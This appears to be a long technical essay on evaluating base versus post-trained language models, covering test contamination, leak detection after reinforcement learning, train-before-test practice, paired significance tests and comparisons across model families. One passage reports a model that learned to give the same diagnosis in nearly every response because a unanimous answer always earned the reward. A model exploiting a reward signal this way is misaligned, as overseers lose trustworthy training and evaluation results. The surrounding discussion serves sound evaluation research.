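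Test questions that leak into the pretraining data raise the base model's score. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a base model can solve 60% of new questions of the same kind. If it has memorized the answers to 25 of the test questions and solves 60% of the other 75, it scores 70. If post-training then raises its ability on new questions to 65% but erases the memorized answers, its score falls to 65 even though its ability has improved by five points.

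A leak of test questions into the post-training data has the opposite effect. Suppose post-training lowers a model's ability from 60% to 50% on a 100-question test, but the training data include 30 of the questions, which the model now gets right. It also solves half of the other 70 and scores 65%, so a loss of ten points looks like a gain of five. Grading only the 70 questions that were not in the training data would reveal the loss.

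### Seeing the test and knowing the task

Contamination means that test questions or answers are in the training data. Task familiarity is broader and usually legitimate, as when a model has trained on GSM8K's official training questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, stress that training on the test task is not malpractice. It still makes comparisons unfair, because a model with more of this training will score higher than an equally able model with less.

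Developers generally try to remove contamination but keep familiarity with the task. According to *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), the Tülu 3 recipe drops a training dataset if it overlaps with more than 2% of the evaluation suite. It also says the Flan collection of instruction data deliberately includes GSM8K in its chain-of-thought training data.

A few examples of a task in the training data may be enough to raise a model's score on it. *Task Contamination* (2023) searched the training data of Vicuna and Alpaca, two early assistants made from LLaMA. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another, and Vicuna beat LLaMA on that test by 10.6%. Alpaca's data contained none, and Alpaca beat LLaMA by 3.1%. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so the 33 examples may not explain the whole difference.

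### Finishing half a question

Outsiders can rarely search a model's pretraining data, but they can test whether the model has memorized a benchmark. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) gave models the first part of a benchmark question and had them continue it, always picking the most likely next token. One MATH-500 question asks for how many integers $n$ greater than 1 the number $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power. Given the first 40% of this question, which ends before $2^{24}$ appears, Qwen2.5 7B completed the question word for word and then solved it. Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question about divisors.

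The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed word for word from the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The last 40% of a competition problem is hard to guess word for word, so these questions were very likely in Qwen's training data. The zeros for the two 2025 tests, which appeared after Qwen2.5's release, support this.

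Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the test with more models. Given 80% of each question, three Qwen models answered 58% to 60% correctly on MATH-500 but at most 3.3% on AIME 2025. This gap is weaker evidence of contamination than the word-for-word completions, because AIME is much harder and the models would miss many of its questions even if they saw them in full. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, was a better control. Qwen2.5 32B completed 23.1% of its questions exactly and a Llama model completed 19.9%, so Qwen's success on MATH-500 doesn't come from a general ability to complete questions.

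A model that fails to complete a question may still have seen it, and Tu and colleagues note that the completion test can miss reworded copies. The test also can't show how much a leak raised the score, since the model might have solved many of the remembered questions anyway. But it can help rule out memory as an explanation. For example, Yue and colleagues found the base model's nine-point lead when models were given many attempts on Minerva, where both Qwen models completed only one of the 272 questions. Memorised questions are therefore an unlikely cause of the lead, although Wu and colleagues did not test the 32-billion-parameter model that produced it.

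### Random rewards and fresh arithmetic

Leaked questions could help explain an odd result from 2025, in which reinforcement learning with random rewards improved Qwen models at mathematics. Wu and colleagues reproduced it by rewarding each answer with probability one half, whether or not it was right. Qwen2.5-Math 7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose noticeably, but the same training left Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

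They then wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems no model can have seen. Each problem combines numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in 1 to 20 steps. The exact answers often have many decimal places, so a reward that required an exact match would almost never be paid. For a model's answer $a$ and the true answer $b$, they used

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

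where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 100 and the model says 99.5, the reward is about 0.75.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math improved steadily on five-step and ten-step problems, and its average eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought little or no improvement, and inverted rewards caused performance to collapse.

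Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains from random rewards on MATH-500 came mainly from contamination rather than from Qwen's strength in mathematics. Contamination is a plausible main cause, but the experiment doesn't rule out mathematical strength, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more than being new to the model, and the reward was different too. Much of the gain on MATH-500 also came from adapting to the chat template, since the untrained model did nearly as well without the template.

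Their proposed mechanism doesn't require memory either. GRPO limits how far each update can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. If random rewards move a token past the limit, the clipped objective tends to push it back. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise above 0.6 or fall below 0.4, so the upward and downward pushes roughly cancel. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the token is only pushed back up. Random rewards therefore make likely tokens likelier. This raises accuracy whenever the model's most likely answer tends to be right, whether the model memorised that answer or worked it out. Running the experiment on new competition problems as difficult as MATH-500 would distinguish these two cases.

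### Planting the test in the pretraining data

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, deliberately leaked test questions into training data, so they knew what each model had been trained on. They took four base models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion, and continued pretraining each one in two separate runs of 25 billion tokens. The runs were the same except that one included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions within the first two billion tokens. They then trained each resulting model with SFT or GRPO on the benchmarks' official training questions, which contained no test items.

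The contaminated models' scores jumped when the test questions appeared in their pretraining data, then fell back. By the end of pretraining, they scored about the same as the clean models, so a tester would have found no sign of the leak. After post-training, the contaminated models led again. With one exception, their lead was more than two points on both benchmarks, and the largest was about four. SFT usually produced a wider gap than GRPO.

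A base model and its trained successor have the same pretraining data, but memorised answers from the leak add almost nothing to the base model's score and a few points to the successor's. In a before-and-after comparison, that gain could hide a real loss of two or three points. The pattern also resembles the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues found, in which a little related training restored facts that a model had seemed to lose.

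Kocyigit and Yildirim used two other tests, GSMPlus for mathematics and HumanEval for code, to find out whether the lead reflected better mathematics or remembered answers. After SFT, the contaminated models had no greater advantage on these tests than before, which suggests they had remembered answers. After GRPO, they also led on the other tests, though by a smaller margin. The researchers take this to mean that GRPO turned the leaked questions into more general skill. But GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions, so remembering the originals could help there too, though not on HumanEval.

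All these gaps are small for the size of the tests. By the paper's formula, the 95% margin of error for a difference on GSM8K is about 3.5 points or more when accuracy is between 30% and 70%, and on MBPP's 500 test problems it is about 6 points. Most of the leads are within those margins. The formula treats the two scores as independent, but both models answered the same questions, so a paired comparison might be more precise. It also leaves out variation between training runs, and including it would make the results less certain. The best evidence for a real difference is that almost all the gaps are in the same direction.

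### Detecting a leak after reinforcement learning

Most detection methods look for unusual confidence. The simplest, called Loss, scores each question by the average log probability that the model gives to the tokens of its response. AUROC is the chance that a question from the training data gets a higher score than one the model has never seen. Loss can work well when the model was trained on the test questions themselves. In *From Representation to Readout* (2026), the method's AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.491 for the base model Qwen2 7B, no better than chance, and rose to 0.661 after one pass of SFT on the questions and 0.908 after two.

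Reinforcement learning can make contamination hard to detect again. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added half of the questions from six reasoning benchmarks to an SFT dataset, with worked solutions by QwQ-32B. They trained two instruct models on this dataset and then ran GRPO on other questions. The table shows AUROC, averaged over the benchmarks, for two detection methods, Loss and LiRA. LiRA compares the model's log probability with that of a reference model.

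| Model and detector | After contaminated SFT | After 64 GRPO steps | After 156 GRPO steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LiRA | 0.891 | 0.801 | 0.718 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Loss | 0.755 | 0.613 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LiRA | 0.873 | 0.636 | 0.546 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Loss | 0.853 | 0.680 | 0.594 |

The models still benefited from the leak after GRPO. Qwen's average score was 47.2% after the contaminated SFT and 45.6% after GRPO, while Llama's went from 40.7% to 41.7%. The paper puts Qwen's remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but that figure compares the model after GRPO with a clean model that had only SFT. Compared with clean models given the same GRPO, the inflation is 5.0 points for Qwen and 6.3 for Llama.

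GRPO makes the leak harder to detect because it raises the model's confidence on questions it has never seen, so they look like the ones it trained on. The cause seems to be the same clipping rule that matters for random rewards. For the Qwen model, Loss had an AUROC of 0.613 after ordinary GRPO and 0.733 after GRPO without clipping. After a simpler method, which samples answers and fine-tunes on the correct ones, the AUROC was 0.775, but it fell to 0.576 when importance weights and clipping were added. Wang and colleagues also offer a proof, which assumes that the reinforcement learning uses the benchmark's own questions. Their experiments are stronger evidence because they used other questions.

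Leaks are also hard to detect in models that could already reason at length. When the researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek's distilled eight-billion-parameter Llama on half of the test questions, its average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but LiRA's AUROC for detecting the leak was only 0.613. The model's confidence rose by similar amounts on the half it had trained on and the half it hadn't seen, so some of the gain may come from learning to solve this kind of problem.

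Other methods can detect some of the contamination. *LaRA* (2026) examines a model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities, and reaches an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79 on checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen questions, it detects 31% to 38% of seen ones. Older detectors perform close to chance when the test questions are used only as prompts for reinforcement learning, with average AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.59 for one Qwen model in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025).

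A leak from pretraining may be easier to trace, at least when a whole collection of documents has leaked. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) planted real documents in OLMo 2's training data and found that 89% of their measurable effect survived the official post-training. However, detecting that a model had seen a whole collection was far easier than detecting that it had seen a particular document. A detector that finds no leak is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model never saw the test. Questions written after the training data were collected are safer.

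### Giving every model the same practice

Writing new test questions keeps leaked answers from inflating scores, but it doesn't account for some models having had more practice with the task than others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues correct for this by fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it, an approach now called train-before-test. They found that newer models scored higher on MMLU than older ones with the same amount of pretraining compute, but that after this fine-tuning, both followed the same trend.

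*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to many benchmarks, which often disagree about which model is better. Across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, Zhang (2026) reports an average Kendall's τ of 0.52 when the models get no practice. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agree on which of two models is better about 76% of the time. The method may also favor honest competition. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, a closely related protocol called tune-before-test has a single stable outcome, in which models are ranked by their underlying quality.

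Choosing the practice data is difficult. AIME has no official training set, and MMLU's consists largely of reading comprehension. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B separately on a thousand examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

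Wang and Heckel therefore let the model practise on the test questions without showing it the answers. Their method has two stages, both using GRPO:

1. The model trains on a single question with a known answer. For MATH-500 this is an easy question from the test itself, and for AIME it is a question from 2023. This stage teaches the expected format.
2. The model answers each test question 32 times. The most common answer counts as correct, and the model earns a reward for each response that agrees with it.

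The model then takes the test. After this treatment, the correlation between model rankings on two sets of mathematics word problems, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Both stages can be necessary. On a set of clinical cases, a small Qwen model that skipped the first stage learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because a unanimous answer always earns the reward.

### A 27-point lead that nearly vanished

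Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math 7B and models that other researchers had fine-tuned from it. In the published results, the fine-tuned models scored an average of 27.07 points higher than the base model. After every model received the same training on the task, the gap nearly disappeared, and the base model scored higher than several of the fine-tuned ones. DeepSeek's distilled model, which had been trained on R1's reasoning, still scored clearly higher than the base model.

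A starker example is a Llama model with three billion parameters, whose published MATH-500 score was 0.6%, compared with 50.0% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. After practice, the two models scored 40.5% and 46.3%. A model that scores 0.6% must usually be failing to give a readable answer, so the original 49-point gap was a poor measure of ability.

But the trained Llama model's score fell by almost four points, which more practice is unlikely to cause. The likely reason is that Wang and Heckel took the scores from before practice from published papers but ran the later tests themselves, with a limit of 3,072 tokens per response. Part of the change in the gap could therefore come from differences in prompts and settings. The token limit may also understate the lead of DeepSeek's distilled model, which tends to write long solutions.

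### Whether the base model could do it all along

Wang and Heckel infer that the base model had largely the same reasoning ability as its successors and lacked only familiarity with the task. But they tested the base model after it had been through reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions. This second stage runs for 300 steps with four questions each, which is more than two passes through MATH-500 and 20 passes through the 60 AIME questions from 2024 and 2025. Equal scores afterwards show that this training brought the base model to the same level as the other recipes did, but not that it was already at that level before.

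This objection applies more to the first stage, because one easy question can teach a model to box its answer but can hardly teach it much mathematics. For Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B on MATH-500, the second stage alone raised accuracy more than the first stage alone did. The case for mere unfamiliarity is therefore weaker than it would be if the first stage had closed most of the gap.

Majority voting gives another reason to expect the gap to shrink. Suppose a base model gets half of its attempts right, and the right answer is its most common one on 70% of the questions. If the second stage worked perfectly, the model would give its most common answer every time and score 70%. A fine-tuned model that already gives nearly the same answer every time would gain almost nothing. Karouzos and colleagues found that on GSM8K, voting helped the Olmo 3 base model far more than it helped Think. On this account,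 the fine-tuned models had become more reliable at reaching answers that the base model already favoured.

Memorization may also contribute, because Qwen2.5-Math could complete more than half of the truncated MATH-500 questions. Training without answers might bring out memorized solutions. Memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the average gap was also small across a wider set of tests that included AIME 2025.

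The researchers checked whether the models had adapted only to the questions they practised on. They split MATH-500 in half at random, let 11 models practise on one half (250 questions) and tested them on both. Accuracy was almost the same on both halves. This is good evidence against overfitting to individual questions, at least for models of up to three billion parameters and with a lower learning rate than in the main experiments. It doesn't separate learning from elicitation, because a model that had learned new mathematics from the first half would also do better on the second. It also doesn't rule out memory, since any leak of MATH-500 probably covered both halves.

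A more informative check would be to let the base model practise only on easy questions and then test it on hard, recent ones. Another would be to compare the models' pass@k at large $k$ before any practice.

### What practice can reveal about a loss

The same reasoning applies when post-training appears to have done damage. If a post-trained model scores below its base model, but the gap closes after both get the same brief practice, the model probably still had the ability and the test failed to elicit it. Llama 3 70B Instruct's 33-point deficit on GSM8K, most of which disappeared with worked examples, would be a good candidate for this check. If the gap persists, real damage becomes more likely and unfamiliarity less likely. As with gains, the practice should be too brief to reteach the ability, or a real loss will look like a failure of elicitation.

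Practice can also reveal a loss in reasoning that familiarity with the benchmark was hiding. A post-trained model that has seen thousands of GSM8K-style questions may match its base model on GSM8K even if its reasoning has got worse. Giving the base model similar practice would remove that advantage. This may be why Wang and Heckel's base model overtook several fine-tuned ones, although some models may respond better to the practice than others.

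A loss that disappears with practice still matters to people who use the model as released. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing without practice to measure how ready a model is for deployment, and with practice to measure what it could achieve after adaptation.

The test-time version is unsuitable for studying some kinds of loss. Rewarding agreement makes a model's answers more alike and raises its confidence, so it would damage calibration and variety in both models and could hide a difference between them. Wang and Heckel also note that majority voting doesn't suit code, because two correct programs can look different.

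Practice does not remove contamination either, and it may make the effects worse. Kocyigit and Yildirim's SFT on clean GSM8K training questions was in effect the practice stage of train-before-test, and it widened the gap between contaminated and clean models. To correct for both contamination and unequal familiarity with the task, a tester needs to give both models equal practice on one set of questions, then test them on another set written after both were trained.

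## Comparing base and post-trained models across families

Giving both models equal practice and testing them on new questions can make the comparison within a matched pair fair, but the result still describes only one developer's training of one base model. Testing pairs from several model families shows whether a loss in reasoning occurs with post-training in general or only with one developer's recipe.

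Even the direction of a change can differ between model families. Tu and colleagues tested instruct and reasoning models on factual questions. They calculated accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) only for questions that both models attempted.

| Instruct model → reasoning model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct → R1 distilled | 1,136 → 102 | 12.5 → 10.5 | 0.598 → 0.692 |
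| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct → R1 distilled | 2,492 → 76 | 17.4 → 17.5 | 0.591 → 0.640 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 480 → 81 | 27.5 → 34.6 | 0.496 → 0.317 |

All three reasoning models attempted far more questions. But reasoning training appeared to harm calibration in the Qwen models and improve it in the DeepSeek models, so the conclusion would depend on which family was tested. The distilled Qwen models learned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and R1 by reinforcement learning, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning also had a higher ECE than the instruct models, though only barely at 32 billion parameters.

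### Why families are not interchangeable

Developers use "base model" to mean quite different things. The Olmo 3 base model was trained on instruction data and reasoning traces late in pretraining, and output lengths suggest that others were too. On AIME 2024, Tu and colleagues measured a median output of 1,201 tokens for the base model Qwen2.5-Math 7B and 21,716 for Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-Base. The SFT version of MiMo had a shorter median, 13,012. The base model's median fell to 6,390 on the easier MATH problems, so it was not simply generating text until it reached the limit. Its pretraining data probably already included long reasoning.

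A developer who moves reasoning data from post-training into pretraining will raise the base model's score and shrink the measured gain, even if the finished model is identical. Post-training also varies between developers, so one instruct model may have had only SFT while another had SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. The families are also not independent of one another. Olmo 3 Think was trained partly on answers generated by Qwen3, so a result that appears in both families is weaker evidence than the same result in two independent families.

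Outside researchers can't compare the leading closed models with their base models, because the developers don't publish the base models. The developers' public comparisons often use an earlier release instead. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's launch post for Claude Mythos 5 compares its rate of misaligned behaviour with that of Opus 4.8. All four models have been through post-training, so these comparisons can't show what was lost in post-training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model with two levels of safeguards. Comparing those two could show what is lost by adding safeguards, but not what post-training did.

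Few developers have published comparisons of calibration before and after post-training since OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. Anthropic counts calibration as part of honesty, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, but that does not show how post-training affected the model's calibration.

### Whether a base model's answers measure reasoning

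Chan and colleagues object to testing base models for reasoning at all, on the principle that a test should match what a model learned to do. Suppose researchers train a classifier to tell benign tumours from malignant ones, then use it to guess patients' gender, and it does worse on older patients. That wouldn't show that such classifiers have a biased way of predicting gender, because nobody trained them to predict it. Similarly, a base model learned to write plausible text, so on this view its conclusions, whether valid or invalid, are by-products of writing plausibly.

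In one experiment, 13 base models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families completed 7,600 prompts of a valid form. One begins "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner", adds that Ann had lunch, and ends with "Therefore". The right completion is that Sam made dinner. Another 7,600 prompts had an invalid form, in which the second sentence stated that Sam made dinner. Most of the models usually completed both forms with whichever half of the first sentence the second had left out, so in the invalid form they concluded that Ann had lunch, which doesn't follow. Two known mechanisms inside language models are enough to produce this pattern. One picks the name that the text has not repeated, and the other copies the words that followed that name earlier.

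The experiment is good evidence that these models don't check validity when they complete a sentence of this kind. But Chan and colleagues tested only base models, so their experiment doesn't show that post-trained models would do better on the same text. Copying names and phrases can't explain how base models solve multi-step word problems whose answers aren't in the prompt.

In a matched pair, the base model's tendency to write plausible mistakes on problems it can solve mostly hides damage from post-training. Suppose the base model can solve 80% of a set of problems but writes such a mistake on a tenth of those, so it scores 72%. If the post-trained model can solve only 76% but makes no such mistakes, it scores 76%, and a four-point loss in ability looks like a four-point gain. If a post-trained model scores lower despite this advantage, the base model's tendency can't explain the drop,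 although lucky guesses or memorised answers could.

Chan and colleagues recommend that researchers concentrate on post-trained models. That suits studies of how assistants reason, but it would rule out measuring what post-training took away. They accept that base scores help to predict performance after post-training, and that steering a base model towards following instructions can control for its difficulty in following them. They doubt that worked examples are a reliable control, because a model may copy only their format. The objection to testing base models applies less to tests that use probabilities directly, such as the MMLU calibration tests, because base models are trained to assign probabilities to text.

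### Testing the same questions twice

Suppose a base model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly. After post-training it misses 40 questions that it used to get right and solves 25 that it used to miss, so its accuracy falls by 3 points. If the tester treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.025$$

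The drop is about 1.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 24% of the time.

But both models answered the same questions, and on 435 of them the result didn't change. McNemar's test uses only the other 65. If training made no overall difference, each change would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains,

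$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{15}{\sqrt{65}} \approx 1.9$$

The probability of a difference this large falls to about 6%, or 8% with an exact calculation. The same answers now provide much stronger evidence, though it still falls short of the usual 5% threshold. The 95% interval runs from roughly zero to a loss of about 6 points, so "no significant loss" would be a misleading summary.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend an exact one-sided version of the test, which checks only for losses and would give about 4% here. They designed it to check whether compressing a model had damaged it. Post-training can easily raise scores, so a one-sided test is fair only if the tester chose it before seeing the results. In their example, storing some of the internal values of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct less precisely lowered its score by 0.79 points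 across several benchmarks. An unpaired test could not establish a drop that small, but the paired test gave a probability of about 0.00002.

Pairing helps less after post-training than after compression, because more answers change between right and wrong. When the true difference is small, the standard error of a paired difference is about $\sqrt{f/N}$, where $f$ is the share of questions whose answers change in this way and $N$ is the number of questions. Kübler and colleagues put $f$ at about 10% for compressed models, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points on 500 questions. Harmon and colleagues found that, after correction for guessing, Llama 3.1 Instruct lost correct answers on 10.8% of questions and gained them on 11.4%. That puts $f$ at about 22% and the standard error at 2.1 points, not far below the 2.5 points of the unpaired test.

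Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions a paired test needs:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference the tester wants to detect, and $K$ is the number of answers each model gives to each question. The variance $\omega^2$ measures how much the gap between the models' true success rates varies from question to question, while $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each model's repeated answers to one question vary. The constants correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. With $\omega^2 = 1/9$ and no variation between repeated answers, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. With Miller's illustrative value of 1/6 for both $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, it takes about 3,900 questions if each model answers each question once,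 or 1,260 if each answers ten times.

Questions that share material give a less precise score than the same number of unrelated questions. DROP has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several questions. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error of a model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

### Small tests and repeated runs

AIME has 30 questions. At 50% accuracy, the standard error of a score is $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or about 9 points, so the 95% interval extends 18 points in each direction. Even that may be too narrow, since *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula tends to understate the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model gets all 30 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero. For the same score, the Wilson interval,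 a common alternative, runs from 89% to 100%.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the variance of a model's results into two parts, one from differences between questions and the other from differences between repeated answers to the same question. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the second. For example, a model that always solves the same 15 of 30 AIME questions will score 50% in every run, but it might score 40% or 60% on another 30 questions of the same difficulty.

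Pairing and averaging work best together. Wang calculates that when two models score near 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems, an unpaired test needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing while averaging over many answers per question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much scores change when the questions stay the same. They ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed. They describe the standard deviation as 5 to 15 points, but in their main results most models have one between 2 and 9 on AIME 2024, and usually below 2 on MATH-500. Other settings mattered as well:

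- Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points.
- Changing top-p, which restricts sampling to the likeliest tokens, moved them by up to 8.
- Running the same model on different computer clusters moved its AIME score by up to 8.
- Two testing programs gave s1.1 7B scores of 22.2% and 17.7%.

Scores can still vary at a temperature of zero because rounding errors can change a long answer. Kübler and colleagues cite differences of up to 9 points for reasoning models under changes that should have had no effect. Miller also warns that a low temperature can make a score depend more on which questions are chosen. For example, if a model gets one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, at temperature zero it will always get the first right and the second wrong.

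Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math 7B scored lower than the base model on AIME 2024 (15.7% against 20.7%) but higher on MATH-500 (82.9% against 64.3%). Each AIME score averages ten runs, and the standard error from repeated runs is only about 1.7 points, so the drop is probably not due to random seeds. Tu and colleagues saw a similar drop, from 15.6% to 12.2%.

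But a five-point fall on AIME is one and a half questions. Both teams found that the instruct model did slightly better than the base model on AIME 2025. Judging by Wu and colleagues' completion test, this base model had seen some of the AIME 2024 questions but probably none from 2025. The instruct model may therefore have scored lower because it no longer produces a few memorised answers. In Tu and colleagues' runs, the instruct model in each of the three other Qwen2.5 pairs scored about two points higher than its base model on AIME 2024.

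### Published gains under common conditions

Both teams also retested models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, using one set of conditions for all of them. The table shows AIME 2024 scores for three models trained from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs, and Tu and colleagues averaged 32 answers per question.

| Model | Published score | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
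| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | | 28.7 | 31.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Open-RS3's gain disappears in both retests, while DeepScaleR keeps a lead of seven or eight points. STILL-3 leads by six points in one retest and by almost nothing in the other, so a single retest isn't conclusive either. Retesting can also raise a score. Tu and colleagues measured 85.7% on AMC 2023 for an NVIDIA model with a published score of 79.3%. They warn that some of these differences arise because the published figures used other metrics and sampling settings.

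These repeated runs measure only the noise in testing. Repeating the post-training with a new seed might produce a somewhat different model, but a released family normally contains only one finished training run of each kind.

### How much three families can prove

Suppose post-training lowers scores in all three families a researcher tests. Even if it were equally likely to raise or lower scores in any family, all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time, since $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 0.25$. A two-sided sign test needs six families in agreement for its p-value to fall below 5%. Asking more questions makes each family's result more precise but doesn't add a family, and neither does testing four sizes of Qwen, because they share data and methods.

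The sizes of the losses are more informative than their direction. If the three losses are 2, 3 and 4 points, a $t$-test that treats each family as one observation gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 5.5 points for the average loss. If they are 1, 3 and 5 points, the average is the same, but the interval runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 8. Both calculations assume that the families are a fair sample of all the ways developers post-train models, but three open families chosen for convenience are not a fair sample.

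### Predicting what people choose

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares many base and post-trained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. It introduces Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. In one experiment, people decided whether "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were English words. Given the instructions and a participant's earlier responses, a model assigns a probability to the next response. Its score is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the participants' actual responses, so a lower score means a better fit.

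The base model fit human behavior better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues express the gap as Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. The gap averaged 0.11 for instruct models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with added vision. These effects are small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.11 would mean that a random post-trained score was worse than a random base score 53% of the time.

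The gap grew over successive generations of Qwen. For instruct models, it averaged 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models' fit improved over the same period, so part of the growth may come from better base models rather than more damaging post-training. The trend also comes from one family, and the latest generations have no large base models to test.

The chat template didn't cause the gap. In the main comparison, both models read the same plain transcript, and adding the template made the instruct models fit even worse, especially in Qwen3. Binz and colleagues also found that the gap isn't fully explained by post-trained models being too certain to capture how variable people are. Greater certainty alone wouldn't change a model's most likely response, so that response would match people's choices as often as before. But on experiments with a fixed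 set of choices, the post-trained models also predicted fewer choices correctly.

A model can predict people's answers less well while reasoning better. Suppose 60% of people give the wrong answer to a trick question and 40% give the right one. A model that assigns those same probabilities has an average score of 0.67. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 95% is much better at the question but scores 1.82, a far worse fit. Its most likely answer also matches only 40% of people instead of 60%, so the check on certainty can't be used to distinguish better reasoning from damage. The gap was largest in reasoning and in the psychology of language, and Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites human biases that the base model had captured. Many of the other experiments, such as word association, have no correct answer.

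The loss still matters to anyone who wants to simulate people, but it depends on what the training rewards. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of psychology experiments, predicted behaviour in new tasks better after fine-tuning than before, with an average $d$ of 0.28.

### A protocol for the next comparison

A study of whether post-training damages reasoning across families could proceed as follows.

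1. Choose at least six families from different developers, each with a post-trained model and the exact base model it came from. Record the training stages and any instruction or reasoning data in pretraining. Treat several sizes from one developer as one family, and test intermediate checkpoints where the developer has released them.
2. Use about 1,260 questions written after all the models' training data, with ten answers per question from each model. By Miller's formula and illustrative values, this is enough to detect a 3-point difference within a pair. Keep a separate set of questions for choosing prompts and for any practice.
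3. Match the number of answers, the serving software, the hardware and the grading within each pair. Set the output limit high enough that almost no answer is cut off.
4. Vary the prompt. Give both models the same plain text, then give each its own best prompt, chosen from an equal number of candidates on the separate questions. Do the same for temperature. Grade everything with at least two answer readers, and read a random sample of the unreadable replies by hand.
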